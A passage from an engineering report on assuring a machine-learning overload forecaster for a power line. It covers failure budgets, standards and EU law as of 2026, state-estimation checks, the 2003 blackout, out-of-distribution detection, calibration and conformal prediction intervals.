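where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which brings the result down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The network must therefore have a *recall*, the share of real signs it detects, of at least 0.9 per image. A target of two failures in 10,000 has become a permitted miss in every ten images, because the network gets 12 chances.

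The last step sets the size of the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of random samples, gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where n is the number of independent samples, ε the tolerated gap between the measured and true miss rates, and δ the chance of exceeding it. Pai takes ε = 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001. The test then needs 26,393 images.

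The sign calculation depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. Pai states this assumption openly and discusses its implications. Suppose low sun blinds the camera in one approach out of 1,000, so that the network misses all 12 images. The average miss rate per image would barely rise, from 0.1 to about 0.101, still well below 0.124. But the detector would miss at least one sign in 1,000, five times the target. Recall averaged over single images would hardly reveal the problem, so testers would have to count failures over whole approaches.

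The line model makes only one forecast early enough to act on for each overload, so repetition does not help it. Its budget of 0.05 therefore requires a recall of 0.95, measured on the half-hours in which the line would have overloaded. The other 17,480 half-hours in the year do not count towards recall. With Pai's tolerance and formula, the company would need 26,393 independent overloads, or 660 years of records, to show that the model meets the target. It therefore needs either a test that requires fewer overloads or a less exact claim.

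The order of steps in Pai's method is still worth copying because it starts from the harm and ends with a metric. A supplier who offers "98 percent accuracy" has started from whatever was easy to measure. The method also treats the network's poor performance as a random failure in the fault tree, which Pai acknowledges is a departure from normal practice. This treatment is defensible for a fixed network as long as the operational profile does not change.

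### Standards and law in December 2026

The official documents for assuring a class II model such as the line network are unfinished. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 covers class I software, but it covers class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. The draft does not cover class III software, although engineers may apply SILs to the hardware that runs it.

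The final vote on part 1 of the new edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the publication date, so assessors are still using the 2010 edition. The new edition will clarify the status of AI, but it mostly refers engineers to other documents for methods.

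TS 22440 seems further behind. The first of its three parts contains requirements for use alongside functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body. The second will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and the third will contain examples. Committee members finished voting on an early version of the third part, called a committee draft, on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*). A company that claims class II today therefore has to put together its own extra requirements, using TR 5469 as a source of ideas, and persuade an assessor that they are enough.

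CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment of April 2026 to the European software standard EN 50716, gives railway engineers guidance on AI but adds no technical requirements. Comments closed on 26 June, and CENELEC forecasts publication in April 2027. The draft lists four problems that engineers cannot yet be confident of solving. Three also apply to the line model: incomplete training data, a structure that nobody can analyse, and the difficulty of checking that the model has learned the correct function. The fourth covers both deliberate attacks and models that do not represent cause and effect.

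The draft also explains that the standard's restrictive table on software design does not apply directly to support tools. Railway engineers therefore have more freedom to use AI to draft tests or documents than to control trains.

In the European Union, a component's legal category depends on its use. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to an extract in Myklebust and colleagues. The line function would very probably qualify if the safety case relies on it to prevent overloads. A forecast that only helps operators plan the day is less likely to qualify. The duties for listed systems now start on 2 December 2027. They were postponed by an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters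 Into Force* (July 2026). The grid company has a year to prepare, but it may have the final texts of the likely technical standards for little of that time.

British practice is less tied to a list. Former inspectors from the nuclear and workplace safety regulators helped to write *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), though it is not official guidance from those regulators. According to the guide, the enforcing authorities expect companies to demonstrate that a system is safe, normally by conforming to standards. Where no suitable standard exists, a company can argue from first principles, and the guide recommends precaution if the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is real. The IET expects companies to need alternative safety arguments for AI because its methods differ so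 much from those in the safety standards. A company could therefore use the line model, but it would have to justify that choice.

### The agencies' advice on which uses to allow

In voluntary guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to consider whether a plant needs AI at all, and whether an established technology would do the job, before choosing a newer and more complicated one. The agencies say owners who go ahead should test the system away from live equipment first, and should keep control over which AI features are switched on. The guidance does not use SILs or technology classes.

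The agencies advise that "AI such as" language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, which may also apply to other kinds of AI. Fabricated answers, one of their reasons, are typical of language models, but the agencies also doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. Read strictly, the advice would keep the line network out of the safety function. It could be read more leniently because the same guidance advises owners to limit AI control without a human in the loop, rather than forbid it.

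The advice is sound for language models, given the evidence an assessor could offer today. Such a model would probably fall into class III, and at level A1 the company would have no accepted way to show that the model met even a modest budget. The case is less clear for the line network. The agencies worry about problems that escalate before operators notice, which is a good reason to keep the relay whatever the network's test results.

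Adding an operator's approval would follow the guidance more closely, but the operator then becomes part of the function and uses some of its budget. An alarm at 17:30 leaves 18 minutes to decide, since the power stations need 12. Most alarms are false, so the operator might wrongly reject, say, one real alarm in ten. Four overloads a year would then go uncorrected even if the network never missed one, and this would use the whole budget of 0.1. The company would need clearer displays and better training to reduce the wrong rejections, or a more reliable relay to compensate for them. It should find out what the better relay costs before it commits years to trying to prove the network.

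## Verify the state of the plant before acting

The line's budget allows faulty or late data to cause one missed overload in 100, which is 0.4 a year at 40 overloads a year. If a meter stuck on one reading and nobody noticed during a cold week with four overloads, the four misses would use up ten years' allowance. The automatic function therefore has to check the state of the plant before it orders a shift, and check afterwards that the shift happened.

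The order of the checks matters, because comparing two meters means little if one of the readings is ten minutes old.

| Check | Test on the invented line | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time and range | Reading is under two minutes old and between 0 and 650 MW | Discard the reading |
| Redundant sensors | Any two meters agree within 18 MW | Find out which is wrong, or use neither |
| Physical laws | Readings fit the network equations | Remove the worst reading and estimate again |
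| Equipment status | Switch positions agree with measured flows | Hold automatic shifts until somebody confirms the position |
| Familiarity | Inputs resemble the training data | Use the fallback instead of the network |
| Response | Power stations changed their output as ordered | Order the shortfall and alert operators |

### Time stamps, ranges and redundant meters

A range check can miss an ordinary fault. When the unit that gathers readings at a substation loses contact, the control system may record a zero. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) distinguishes this from missing data, which removes information without adding anything false. The zero passes the range check because it is a legitimate reading for a disconnected line. The function should therefore reject a zero if the switches at both ends of the line are closed and the line carried 470 MW a few seconds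 earlier.

Redundant meters catch errors that stay within range. Suppose the error of each meter on the line has a standard deviation of 5 MW. The difference between two sound meters then has a standard deviation of about 7 MW and exceeds 18 MW in only about 1 of 100 comparisons. If one meter reads 480 MW and the other 430 MW, at least one is almost certainly wrong, but the function cannot determine which. A third meter usually shows which one is wrong, provided the meters do not share the fault. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text suggests combining redundancy with diversity, including diversity of sensing. The third meter could therefore come from another manufacturer and have its own instrument transformer, which scales the line's current down to a level a meter can handle.

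### State estimation by weighted least squares

Grid operators also check all their readings against the laws of electricity. The state of a grid is the magnitude and phase angle of the voltage at every bus (a junction where lines meet). The phase angle is the timing of the alternating voltage relative to a reference bus. A grid with 118 buses has 235 such numbers, two per bus minus the reference angle. From these numbers, operators can use the network equations to calculate the flow on every line.

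Operators usually have more measurements than unknowns, and the measurements never agree exactly. *Weighted least squares* finds the state x that minimises

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²,

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is the value that the equations predict for it, and σᵢ is the meter's standard deviation. The difference zᵢ − hᵢ(x) is the *residual*. Dividing by σᵢ² gives precise meters more influence.

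For one line with three meters, the only unknown is the load. Suppose they read 480, 482 and 430 MW, each with a standard deviation of 5 MW. The estimate is their average, 464 MW, so the residuals are 16, 18 and −34 MW, and

J = (16² + 18² + 34²) / 5² = 1,736 / 25 ≈ 69.

*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard test. If the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, J follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m is the number of measurements and n is the number of unknowns. Here m − n is 2, so J exceeds 9.2 only 1 percent of the time when the data are sound. A value of 69 is far above that limit, so the function rejects the data.

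Engineers then find the bad meter by dividing each residual by its own standard deviation, here about 4.1 MW, and looking for the largest result. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) uses a limit of three standard deviations for this test. The three meters score 3.9, 4.4 and 8.3. All exceed the limit, although two are fine, because the bad reading has pulled the estimate away from the good ones. Engineers therefore remove only the worst reading and estimate again. The two remaining meters give 481 MW and a J of 0.08, well below the limit of 6.6 for one degree of freedom.

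The test often misses small errors. If one meter reads 15 MW low, J exceeds the limit only about a third of the time. That error moves the estimate by just 5 MW, so missing it does little harm unless other errors add to it.

At a 99 percent limit, the test falsely rejects one sound set of readings in 100. If every rejection blocked the function, these false rejections would use up the whole 0.01 that the budget allows for data faults. Taking a second set of readings ten seconds later prevents most of them. If the meter noise is independent, two sound sets both fail only once in 10,000 times, while a broken meter fails again.

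Engineers may be tempted to loosen the test instead. *Transformer is All You Need* (2026) describes a version of the test for protecting a single piece of equipment, in which a factor k multiplies every σ to make it less sensitive. On the line, setting k to 3 would reduce J from 69 to 7.7, and the 430 MW reading would pass. An assessor should ask where the standard deviations came from, since someone may have raised them to stop nuisance alarms.

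### Errors the residual test misses

Suppose the load is 515 MW, but all three meters read about 50 MW low, at 464, 465 and 466 MW. The estimate is 465 MW and J is 0.08, so the data pass easily even though the line is overloaded. A single mistake could cause this, such as a technician entering the wrong scaling factor for an instrument transformer that all three meters share.

The general condition is easiest to see when the equations are linear, so that z = Hx + e, where the matrix H describes how the state produces the measurements and e is the meter noise. If the readings also contain errors a that can be written as Hc for some c, then

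z = Hx + Hc + e = H(x + c) + e.

These are exactly the readings that working meters would give if the plant were in the state x + c. The estimate moves by c, but the residuals and J do not change. In the three-meter example, H is a column of ones and c is −50 MW.

The same thing can happen to meters in different places. Suppose two lines feed a town, with a meter on each line and a third on the town's supply. If only the first line's meter reads 50 MW low, the town appears to receive 50 MW more than the lines deliver, and J is about 33, above its limit of 6.6. If the town's meter also reads 50 MW low, the readings balance exactly again.

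The equations that describe real grids are nonlinear, but Li and colleagues show that the same reasoning holds for small errors around a given operating point. They focus mainly on attackers, who can construct such errors deliberately if they know or can infer H. They also note that some changes in state hardly affect any measurement, so errors no larger than ordinary noise can move the estimate a long way.

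Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *State Estimation as In-context Tabular Prediction*, also note that a gross error at a *leverage point*, a measurement with unusual influence on the estimate, can pull the estimate close to the faulty reading and escape detection. In the extreme case, a line has one meter and no other measurements to compare it with, so the estimate equals the reading and the residual is always zero.

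An assessor can turn the general condition into a design review. For each shared cause, such as a transformer, a scaling table or a clock, the engineers write down the errors it would produce and calculate whether the residuals would change. If not, they need a measurement that does not depend on that cause. On the line, this might be a sensor that measures how far the wires sag as they heat up. (A meter that drifts by 1 MW a month can also pass every one of these tests for a long time, so it takes a comparison over months to find it.)

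### Line status and the 2003 blackout

The measurement equations depend on which lines are in service. If an estimator's model includes a line that is out of service, the estimator will compare good readings with the wrong predictions. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) gives a separate version of these equations for each network layout.

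Power grid layouts change often. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (Moshtagh, Azimian and colleagues, 2025) examines six months of records from a utility in the eastern United States, with two snapshots a day taken half an hour apart. The number of connected branches (lines and transformers) changed by about two, on average, from one snapshot to the next.

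On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio spread across much of the north-eastern United States and into Canada. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how wrong line statuses disabled MISO's state estimator that afternoon. MISO was the organisation responsible for overseeing grid reliability in much of the Midwest.

At about 12:15, the estimator produced a solution that differed too much from the measurements. An analyst traced the problem to Bloomington-Denois Creek, a 230 kV line in Indiana. The line was out of service, but its status was not yet linked to the estimator automatically. The analyst corrected the status and had a good solution by 13:00. But he had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes so he could investigate the fault, and he forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

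Someone noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. A second line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and disconnected at 14:02. PJM oversaw that area, and the line's status was not linked to MISO's estimator either. At 15:09 a system engineer told the MISO operator that this line seemed to be the problem. The operator replied, wrongly, that it was in service, and the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the estimator work on that assumption. A call to PJM then confirmed that the line was out. The estimator and the software that depended on it were back in full automatic operation by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

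Without a working estimator, MISO could not calculate which lines would overload if another one failed, so it could not warn FirstEnergy, the local utility, in time. The estimator did not cause the blackout, however. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force puts more weight on FirstEnergy's computer failures and on its power lines touching trees.

The residuals showed both times that something was wrong, but MISO had no quick way to find out which status was wrong and no alarm to show that the estimator had stopped running. Similarly, nothing alerted FirstEnergy's operators when their alarm software failed shortly after 14:14, and they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

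For the invented line, the age limit should therefore apply to the state estimate as well as to the meter readings. If the newest estimate is more than two minutes old, the function should stop and alert an operator. The function should also compare each line's reported status with its measured flow. A maintenance crew had earlier disconnected a neighbouring line, but the control system still showed it in service. Meters at both ends of that line would read close to zero, which is suspicious for a connected line on a winter evening. A lightly loaded line can also read close to zero, so the comparison cannot prove that the status is wrong. It can still prompt a call like the one MISO's operator made at 15:29, before the function orders a shift that relies on the disconnected line.

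### Learned state estimators

Learned models can also estimate the state. Jolotia and Pareek gave a pretrained model 500 past sets of measurements with their state estimates, then used it to estimate the state from a new set. In tests on simulated networks, weighted least squares produced no estimate when half of the meters on a 118-bus grid were missing, even though 362 readings remained for 235 unknowns. The learned model produced a full state estimate every time, even with 5 percent of the measurements.

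When weighted least squares returns no estimate, the safety function can switch to its fallback. The learned model always returns an estimate, so it never gives that signal, even when the estimate is poor. With 5 percent of the measurements, its errors were only 1.3 to 4 times smaller than those from simply using each bus's historical average. Such an estimate looks complete but mostly describes a typical day, which limits its value to a function that has to act in unusual conditions.

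The conventional method can also fail without warning. On a small 33-bus network with a single unmetered bus, it returned phase angles that were less accurate than the historical averages, and the bad-data tests did not detect the problem. Jolotia and Pareek's results suggest that software could check for insufficient measurements by calculating the condition number before anyone uses the estimate. The condition number is a standard measure of how close a set of equations is to having no unique solution. It stayed below 10¹³ when the measurements were sufficient and exceeded 10³² when they were not.

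The case for the learned model is stronger when some meters are wrong. With large meter errors at six buses, the conventional method's angle errors grew by a factor of 2.5 to 12.7, even with bad-data tests, while the learned model's grew by a factor of 1.8 to 5. But the 500 past records in this experiment contained no such errors. If a meter had been faulty for a year, its errors would be in the records too, and the learned model could treat them as normal. The model also needed records from the same network layout, so it still required correct line statuses.

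To check a learned estimate, engineers can put it into the network equations and calculate J from the actual readings. The 9.2 limit no longer applies, because the learned estimate does not minimise J, so they would have to set a new limit from records of sound operation. This check also misses any errors that fit the equations. Moshtagh and colleagues include a scheme to detect and correct bad data in their own learned estimator. According to *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of one family of such models, the main open challenge is guaranteeing that they remain reliable under bad data, wrong layouts and distribution shift. Until someone can guarantee this, it is safer to act on the conventional estimate and use the learned one as a cross-check. Acting on the learned estimate would add a second learned model to the safety function, and the company would have to assure both.

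### Inputs unlike the training data

Correct readings can still describe a situation that was absent from the network's training data. *EvEMTBench* (2026) tests learned models that detect faults on power lines. On unfamiliar types of grid, some models reported a fault for nearly every sample, whether or not there was one. A single output would not have revealed the problem. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, classifiers often fail in this way, giving confident but wrong answers, and simple limits on each input are unlikely to find gaps in the training data.

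A common method measures how far an input lies from the training data while allowing for the way inputs vary together. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of inputs, μ their averages in the training data, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how closely it follows the others. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, D² has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are inputs.

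Suppose that on winter evenings the temperature averages 2 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the line's load averages 440 MW with a standard deviation of 20 MW. Colder evenings tend to have higher loads, with a correlation of −0.8. An evening at −4 °C with a load of 470 MW is 1.5 standard deviations from both averages, and its D² is 2.5, well within the 99 percent limit of 9.2. An evening at 8 °C with the same load is also 1.5 standard deviations from both averages, but its D² is 22.5 because the network has hardly ever encountered such a high load in mild weather. Perhaps a neighbouring line is out of service and its power is flowing over this one. Both evenings would have passed separate limits on temperature and load.

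*A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (Melnikov, Dorofieiev and colleagues, 2025) applied this distance to a simulated water network with 33 pressure sensors. Sounding an alarm whenever any one sensor left its usual range gave a false-alarm rate far above the 5 percent target. The combined distance came close to the target and also detected smaller leaks. It also helped to tell leaks from broken sensors, because a biased sensor accounted for most of the distance by itself, while a leak disturbed many sensors, most strongly those nearby. Operators of the line could use the same difference to decide whether to send a technician to a meter or prepare for an unusual evening.

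What a detector treats as normal depends on its training data. In one part of the water network, a leak began in the second week and nobody repaired it, so the alarm stayed on and hid later leaks. Melnikov and colleagues retrained the detector on data that included the first leak. It then found the later ones, but only because it treated the first as normal.

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested several detectors of unfamiliar cases on a simulated local grid, using real records of electricity demand and solar power. The false-alarm rates were 8.4 percent for the Mahalanobis distance, 6.0 percent for the distance to the nearest training examples, and 5.8 percent for disagreement among 11 separately trained models. Zhang does not define the rate in detail, but by the usual convention, which *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets out, it is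 measured at a threshold that catches 95 percent of the unfamiliar cases. Each case was a whole day, so at 8.4 percent, a grid with ten unfamiliar days a year would get about 30 false alarms along with nine or ten real ones.

A day can be unfamiliar without being dangerous. In Zhang's tests, the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of unfamiliarity, had almost no correlation (0.08) with the learned controller's extra limit violations relative to a reference controller. Disagreement among models had a stronger correlation, at 0.46. It was then used to trigger a switch to a fallback controller, with a threshold meant to catch 90 percent of the seriously bad cases. Switching removed 94 percent of the extra violations in the critical cases, but the grid used the fallback on 75.8 percent of the test days. Many of the scenarios were deliberately unusual, so a real grid would probably switch less often.

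Detection can also come too late. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) tested methods for finding faulty rain gauges in real weather station networks. On a Kenyan network where 15 percent of the gauges had faults, the best method raised no false alarms but took about 53 days to detect a fault. Temperature sensors are easier to check, because temperature changes smoothly and neighbouring stations usually agree. Still, the line network depends on a weather feed, and a delay that long could leave a fault undetected for most of a winter.

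### Confirm that the plant responded

An acknowledgement from a power station shows only that the order arrived. The function also needs to verify that the station changed its output and that the line's load responded.

The line's load alone is a poor guide to whether the stations have carried out a shift. At 17:30 the line carries 470 MW, and the load is rising by 1.5 MW a minute. The function orders a 60 MW shift, which should take 20 MW off the line once the stations finish adjusting at 17:42. The load at that time would have been 488 MW without the shift and should be 468 MW with it. An operator would see a fall of only 2 MW and might conclude that nothing had happened. If the stations had carried out only half of the shift, the load would be 478 MW. This 10 MW difference is no larger than the forecast's typical error, so the function could not reliably distinguish a complete shift from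 half of one.

The stations' own output meters provide much clearer evidence, because a change of 60 MW is easy to distinguish from one of 30 MW. They also provide it sooner, since output should have changed by about 15 MW after three minutes if the stations adjust steadily. If it has not moved by 17:33, a second order can still take full effect by 17:45, five minutes before the load passes 500 MW. If the function waited until 17:42 to check, the second order would take full effect four minutes too late.

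If an order seems to have had no effect, it may only be slow, so a second order must not double the change. An instruction to "set output to 340 MW" is safer than one to "reduce output by 60 MW", because a station that receives it twice still ends up at 340 MW.

Sometimes the stations respond correctly but the line's load stays well above the expected 468 MW. The demand forecast may be wrong, or the control system may have incorrect information about the network, such as listing a neighbouring line as in service when it is not. Another shift based on that information could make the overload worse, so the function should stop ordering shifts and hand over to the operators, while the relay continues to protect the line.

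## Put bounds on the prediction

Suppose the plant's state has passed every check and the network forecasts 470 MW for the next half-hour. That is 30 MW below the limit, so the forecast alone does not justify action. Whether the function should act depends on how far the load could rise above the forecast, which engineers can bound in two very different ways.

A *statistical bound* holds with a stated frequency, such as "the load lies within 35 MW of the forecast in 99 percent of half-hours". Engineers estimate it from past forecast errors. A *worst-case bound* holds for every input in a stated region, such as "for any temperature from −10 to 35 °C and any present load from 200 to 500 MW, the forecast stays below 560 MW". Engineers prove it from the network's arithmetic, so it normally limits the forecast and not the load. The actual load could still exceed 560 MW if, for example, a steelworks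 started its furnaces.

### Confidence scores and calibration

Many models attach a confidence score to their output. The score is another number the model computes, not a statistical bound, so a score of 95 percent may be far too high. Suppose a version of the line network gives each of 200 half-hours in a year a 95 percent chance of staying below 500 MW, and the load exceeds that limit in 30 of them. The load stayed below the limit in only 85 percent of the half-hours, so the score was 10 points too high.

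To measure calibration, engineers sort the forecasts into bins by stated probability and compare each bin's average with the observed frequency. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts. If the network is perfectly calibrated in the other 17,320 half-hours, this error is 200/17,520 × 0.10, or about 0.001. That looks excellent, but the one bad bin contains three-quarters of the year's overloads. The *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin, is 0.10 and reveals the problem. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) adds a *conservative calibration error*, which counts only overstatements, because a missed alarm is more dangerous than a false one.

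A common repair is Platt scaling, which replaces a score m with

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · ln(m/(1 − m)) + d)),

where engineers fit c and d to records that they did not use for training. With c = −0.59 and d = 0, a score of 95 percent becomes 85 percent and a score of 99 percent becomes 94 percent. The same curve applies to every forecast, so large errors can remain. After Platt scaling, one of the monitors that Ruchkin and colleagues built for a simulated car was still wrong by 16 points on average and by 32 points in its worst bin.

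Ready-made intervals need the same scrutiny. Some models are well calibrated from the start, but engineers can only find out which by comparing their intervals with outcomes. *pyconformal* (2026) tested a forecasting package's default 90 percent intervals on electricity demand in Victoria and found that they contained the true value only 64.7 percent of the time. *The Cost of Coverage* (Somers, 2026) compared six forecasters at two British wind farms. At the Penmanshiel farm, one model's day-ahead 90 percent intervals contained 78 percent of outcomes, and another's contained 92 percent.

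### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to build an interval with a guarantee that holds for any model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the split version, which works as follows for the line.

1. Train the network on one part of the records, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on n other half-hours and note the absolute error, |load − forecast|, each time.
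3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted miss rate.
4. Add that error to each new forecast and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

For 99 percent coverage, α is 0.01. With 999 past errors, k is 1,000 × 0.99, or 990. If the 990th smallest error is 35 MW, a forecast of 470 MW becomes an interval from 435 to 505 MW. The upper end is above 500 MW, so the function shifts generation.

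The guarantee is that

P(load lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α.

The reason is that if the new error arose in the same way as the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when all of them are sorted by size. It therefore has a 99 percent probability of being among the 990 smallest. This holds even for a poor network, but its interval will be wide.

The argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. Independent errors from an unchanging source are exchangeable. Errors on the training half-hours are not exchangeable with new ones, because training has made them unusually small. Last summer's errors are also not exchangeable with this winter's if cold weather makes the load harder to predict.

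The 99 percent is also an average over all the sets of 999 errors that the engineers might have collected. If the errors are independent, the coverage from one set follows a Beta(990, 10) distribution and lies between about 98.4 and 99.5 percent for nine sets in ten. At the 99 percent level, the method needs at least 99 errors. With fewer, k is larger than n, and only an infinite interval satisfies the guarantee.

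The interval makes the function act far more often, because every forecast above 465 MW now triggers a shift. Suppose there are 700 such forecasts a year, including all 40 overloads. The other 660 shifts are needless. At the earlier rate of one neighbouring overload per 1,000 needless shifts, they would cause 0.66 neighbouring overloads a year, while the company's limit for the first line is 0.04. Engineers can reduce this number slightly by ranking the signed errors (load minus forecast), because only a load above the forecast is dangerous. A larger reduction requires a better forecast or a margin that varies with the conditions.

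### Coverage in the dangerous hours

At 99 percent coverage, the load may fall outside the interval in 175 half-hours a year. The guarantee does not restrict which ones, so they could include all 40 overloads.

Suppose the interval covers 80 percent of outcomes in the stormy 5 percent of half-hours and 100 percent in the rest. Average coverage is then 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 100 = 99 percent. If every overload comes in a storm, and coverage is the same for overloads as for other stormy half-hours, eight of the 40 overloads lie outside the interval. The function could miss all eight, but the forecast's budget allows only two misses.

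Somers found this pattern at the wind farms. The table shows day-ahead results for Kelmarsh, where all four models met the 90 percent target on average. The high-wind columns cover half-hours with a forecast wind speed of at least 11 metres per second. Width is a percentage of the farm's capacity.

| Model | High-wind coverage, one margin for all winds | High-wind coverage, separate margins | Width, one margin | Width, separate margins |
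|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence (output stays as it was) | 75% | 87% | 111% | 112% |
| ARIMA (a classical time-series model) | 53% | 88% | 81% | 75% |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 87% | 89% | 48% | 46% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 89% | 88% | 41% | 41% |

Coverage means little unless the width of the intervals is also considered. The persistence model's intervals met the coverage target, but they were on average wider than the whole range from no output to full output, so they gave an operator no useful information.

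Engineers get the separate margins by running the conformal calculation on each group of conditions, here low, average and high forecast winds. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this method guarantees the stated coverage within every group if the engineers choose the groups in advance and the data are exchangeable. Across both farms, the method reduced the energy outside the intervals in high winds by more than 40 percent and made the intervals slightly narrower overall. Most of that energy was above the intervals, which is the dangerous direction for a line carrying a wind farm's output.

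On the invented line, separate margins might be 60 MW in storms and 25 MW otherwise. The function would then act on forecasts above 440 MW in storms and above 475 MW in calm weather, which would avoid many needless shifts. But each margin has to be set from errors recorded in the same kind of weather, and only about 50 of 999 half-hours are stormy. The engineers would need about six weeks of records to collect 99 stormy half-hours, and the storm margin would then be the largest error among them.

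Splitting the groups ever more finely does not lead to a guarantee for each individual half-hour. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when inputs vary continuously and nothing is known in advance about the data, any method that guaranteed 99 percent coverage at every input would have to return an infinite interval at least 99 percent of the time.

The groups must also use information available when the forecast is made, and that information can be wrong. In 16 percent of the half-hours that had high winds, the weather forecast had predicted average winds. Coverage in those half-hours was only about 55 percent, with or without separate margins. An assessor should therefore check coverage against the weather that occurred as well as the weather forecast.

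Engineers can also calibrate on the overloads alone, because the proof allows groups that depend on the outcome. They sort the forecasts for last year's 40 overloads from highest to lowest and act on any new forecast at least as high as the 39th. The next overload's forecast is equally likely to take any of 41 ranks, so it reaches the threshold with a probability of at least 39/41, or 95.1 percent. This meets the forecast's budget of 0.05 with 40 overloads instead of the 26,393 that Pai's formula required. But the claim is much weaker, because it is an average over possible sets of 40, and about 40 percent of such sets would produce a threshold that catches fewer than 95 percent of overloads. Overloads also come in clusters, so the 40 half-hours may come from only a dozen evenings.

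### Errors that follow one another

Forecast errors are rarely exchangeable in practice. If a cold front makes the 17:30 forecast 25 MW too low, the 18:00 forecast will probably be too low as well. Yet split conformal prediction often works well on such data. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why by limiting how much coverage the dependence can cost. For a model trained on separate data,

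coverage ≥ 1 − α − (τ + L)/(n − L + 1) − 2β(τ).

L is the number of past readings that the model uses, and β(τ) measures how strongly the data before a gap of τ steps still affect the data after it. The formula holds for any τ, so an assessor can use the one that gives the smallest bound on the loss. Suppose the line network uses the last four half-hourly readings and the dependence is negligible after a day, or 48 half-hours. With 999 errors, the loss is at most 52/996, or 5.2 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 99 to 93.8 percent. With 9,999 errors, the loss is at most about half a percentage point. The actual loss is often smaller, but Barber and Pananjady also construct series where it is about a quarter of the maximum, so the formula is not extremely pessimistic.

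It requires a *stationary* series, one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, also assume this, but their theory can allow for long memory, meaning dependence that fades very slowly. They found long memory in New York's load forecast errors. They put 90 percent intervals around the grid operator's day-ahead forecasts for 111,010 hours between January 2014 and August 2026. The intervals covered 89.5 percent of the loads, with an average width of 1,017 MW, or 5.8 percent of the forecast.

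This is strong evidence that a simple method can work for years on a real grid. However, coverage was 83.3 percent in 2016 and 93.4 percent in 2019. In 2016, operators had about two-thirds more misses than the stated rate, and better coverage in later years did not help them. *conformalForecast* (2026) found the same over shorter periods in New South Wales, where coverage was close to 90 percent overall but varied appreciably between stretches of 100 intervals. A company therefore has to keep monitoring coverage while the method is in use.

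*Adaptive conformal inference* responds to such changes by adjusting the permitted miss rate after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the load fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, one miss lowers the permitted rate from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent, which widens the next interval. It then takes 99 covered half-hours to undo the change. The method needs no exchangeability, but it guarantees only that the miss rate approaches 1 percent in the long run. The misses can still come together.

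Three misses in quick succession would push αₜ below zero, and the next interval would be infinite. One adaptive method in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) had an infinite average width on half-hourly demand in New South Wales, although its median width was ordinary. An infinite interval would make the line function act regardless of the forecast. That might be reasonable in a bad storm, but only if the extra shifts are safe.

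The evidence for adaptive methods is mixed. When Somers chose the best adaptive method for each case in hindsight, a score combining interval width and misses improved by an average of 3.5 percent for forecasts half an hour ahead. For forecasts a day ahead, the adaptive methods scored 1 percent worse than the ordinary one. A large step size was especially harmful, widening the day-ahead intervals of the gradient-boosted trees at Kelmarsh from 41 to 71 percent of capacity. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) reported better results on electricity demand in Ordos, where combining several adaptive forecasters kept coverage near 90 percent with narrower intervals than a standard adaptive method. On the Victoria data, *pyconformal* reached the stated level without adaptation, by recalculating the ordinary margin at each forecast from all the errors known so far.

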